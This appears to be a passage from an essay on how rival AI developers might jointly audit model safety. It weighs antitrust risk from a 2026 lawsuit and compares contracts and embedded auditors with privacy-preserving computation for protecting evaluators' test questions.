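American competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, so developers have to be careful about what they discuss and decide together. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman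 had said that safety work need not wait for one.

Lawyers don't seem to think an antitrust exemption is necessary. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The lawsuit is about slowing down, so it won't settle whether developers may share test results. The legal risk of a joint audit probably depends on what the companies learn about each other and what they agree to do with the results. A computation that gives each developer only a total would reveal less about rivals' unreleased products than a meeting to compare results, and an independent auditor could reduce the exchange further. But if the companies promise each other to delay any model that fails, they have made an agreement about when to release products, even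 if the test is encrypted. Each company could avoid such a promise by deciding separately how to respond, though the audit would then have less force.

### Are contracts and embedded auditors enough?

The evidence so far favours contracts over secure computation. METR's staff have worked with four rival developers at once and assessed why a model was safe, which no existing protocol could do. Embedded auditors can read transcripts, question employees and follow up on anything odd. A developer can limit leaks by vetting the auditors, supplying their devices and requiring a gap before they work for a competitor. Trials of privacy-preserving methods have mostly used small models, public data or harmless questions. A developer with a few months and a limited budget would learn more by giving six good evaluators access than by building a secure computation system.

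However, contracts protect the developer much better than the auditor. An evaluator who brings secret questions to OpenAI's offices and runs them on OpenAI's machines has little more than a promise that nobody will record them. An enclave could protect those questions, as the GPT-2 trial was meant to demonstrate. Contracts also work mainly by threatening a penalty after a leak, which does little to help if the leak is a list of prompts that defeat every major model. An auditor can't forget one company's methods before visiting the next, so developers may show a shared auditor less than they would show their own.

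Privacy technology is therefore most useful for narrow jobs inside an ordinary audit, such as protecting the auditor's questions or counting failures that several companies share. It wouldn't give auditors more authority, so it doesn't help an auditor who can't insist on asking a question. Dailymotion approved the researchers' code before running it, and OpenAI decides what else Transluce may see.
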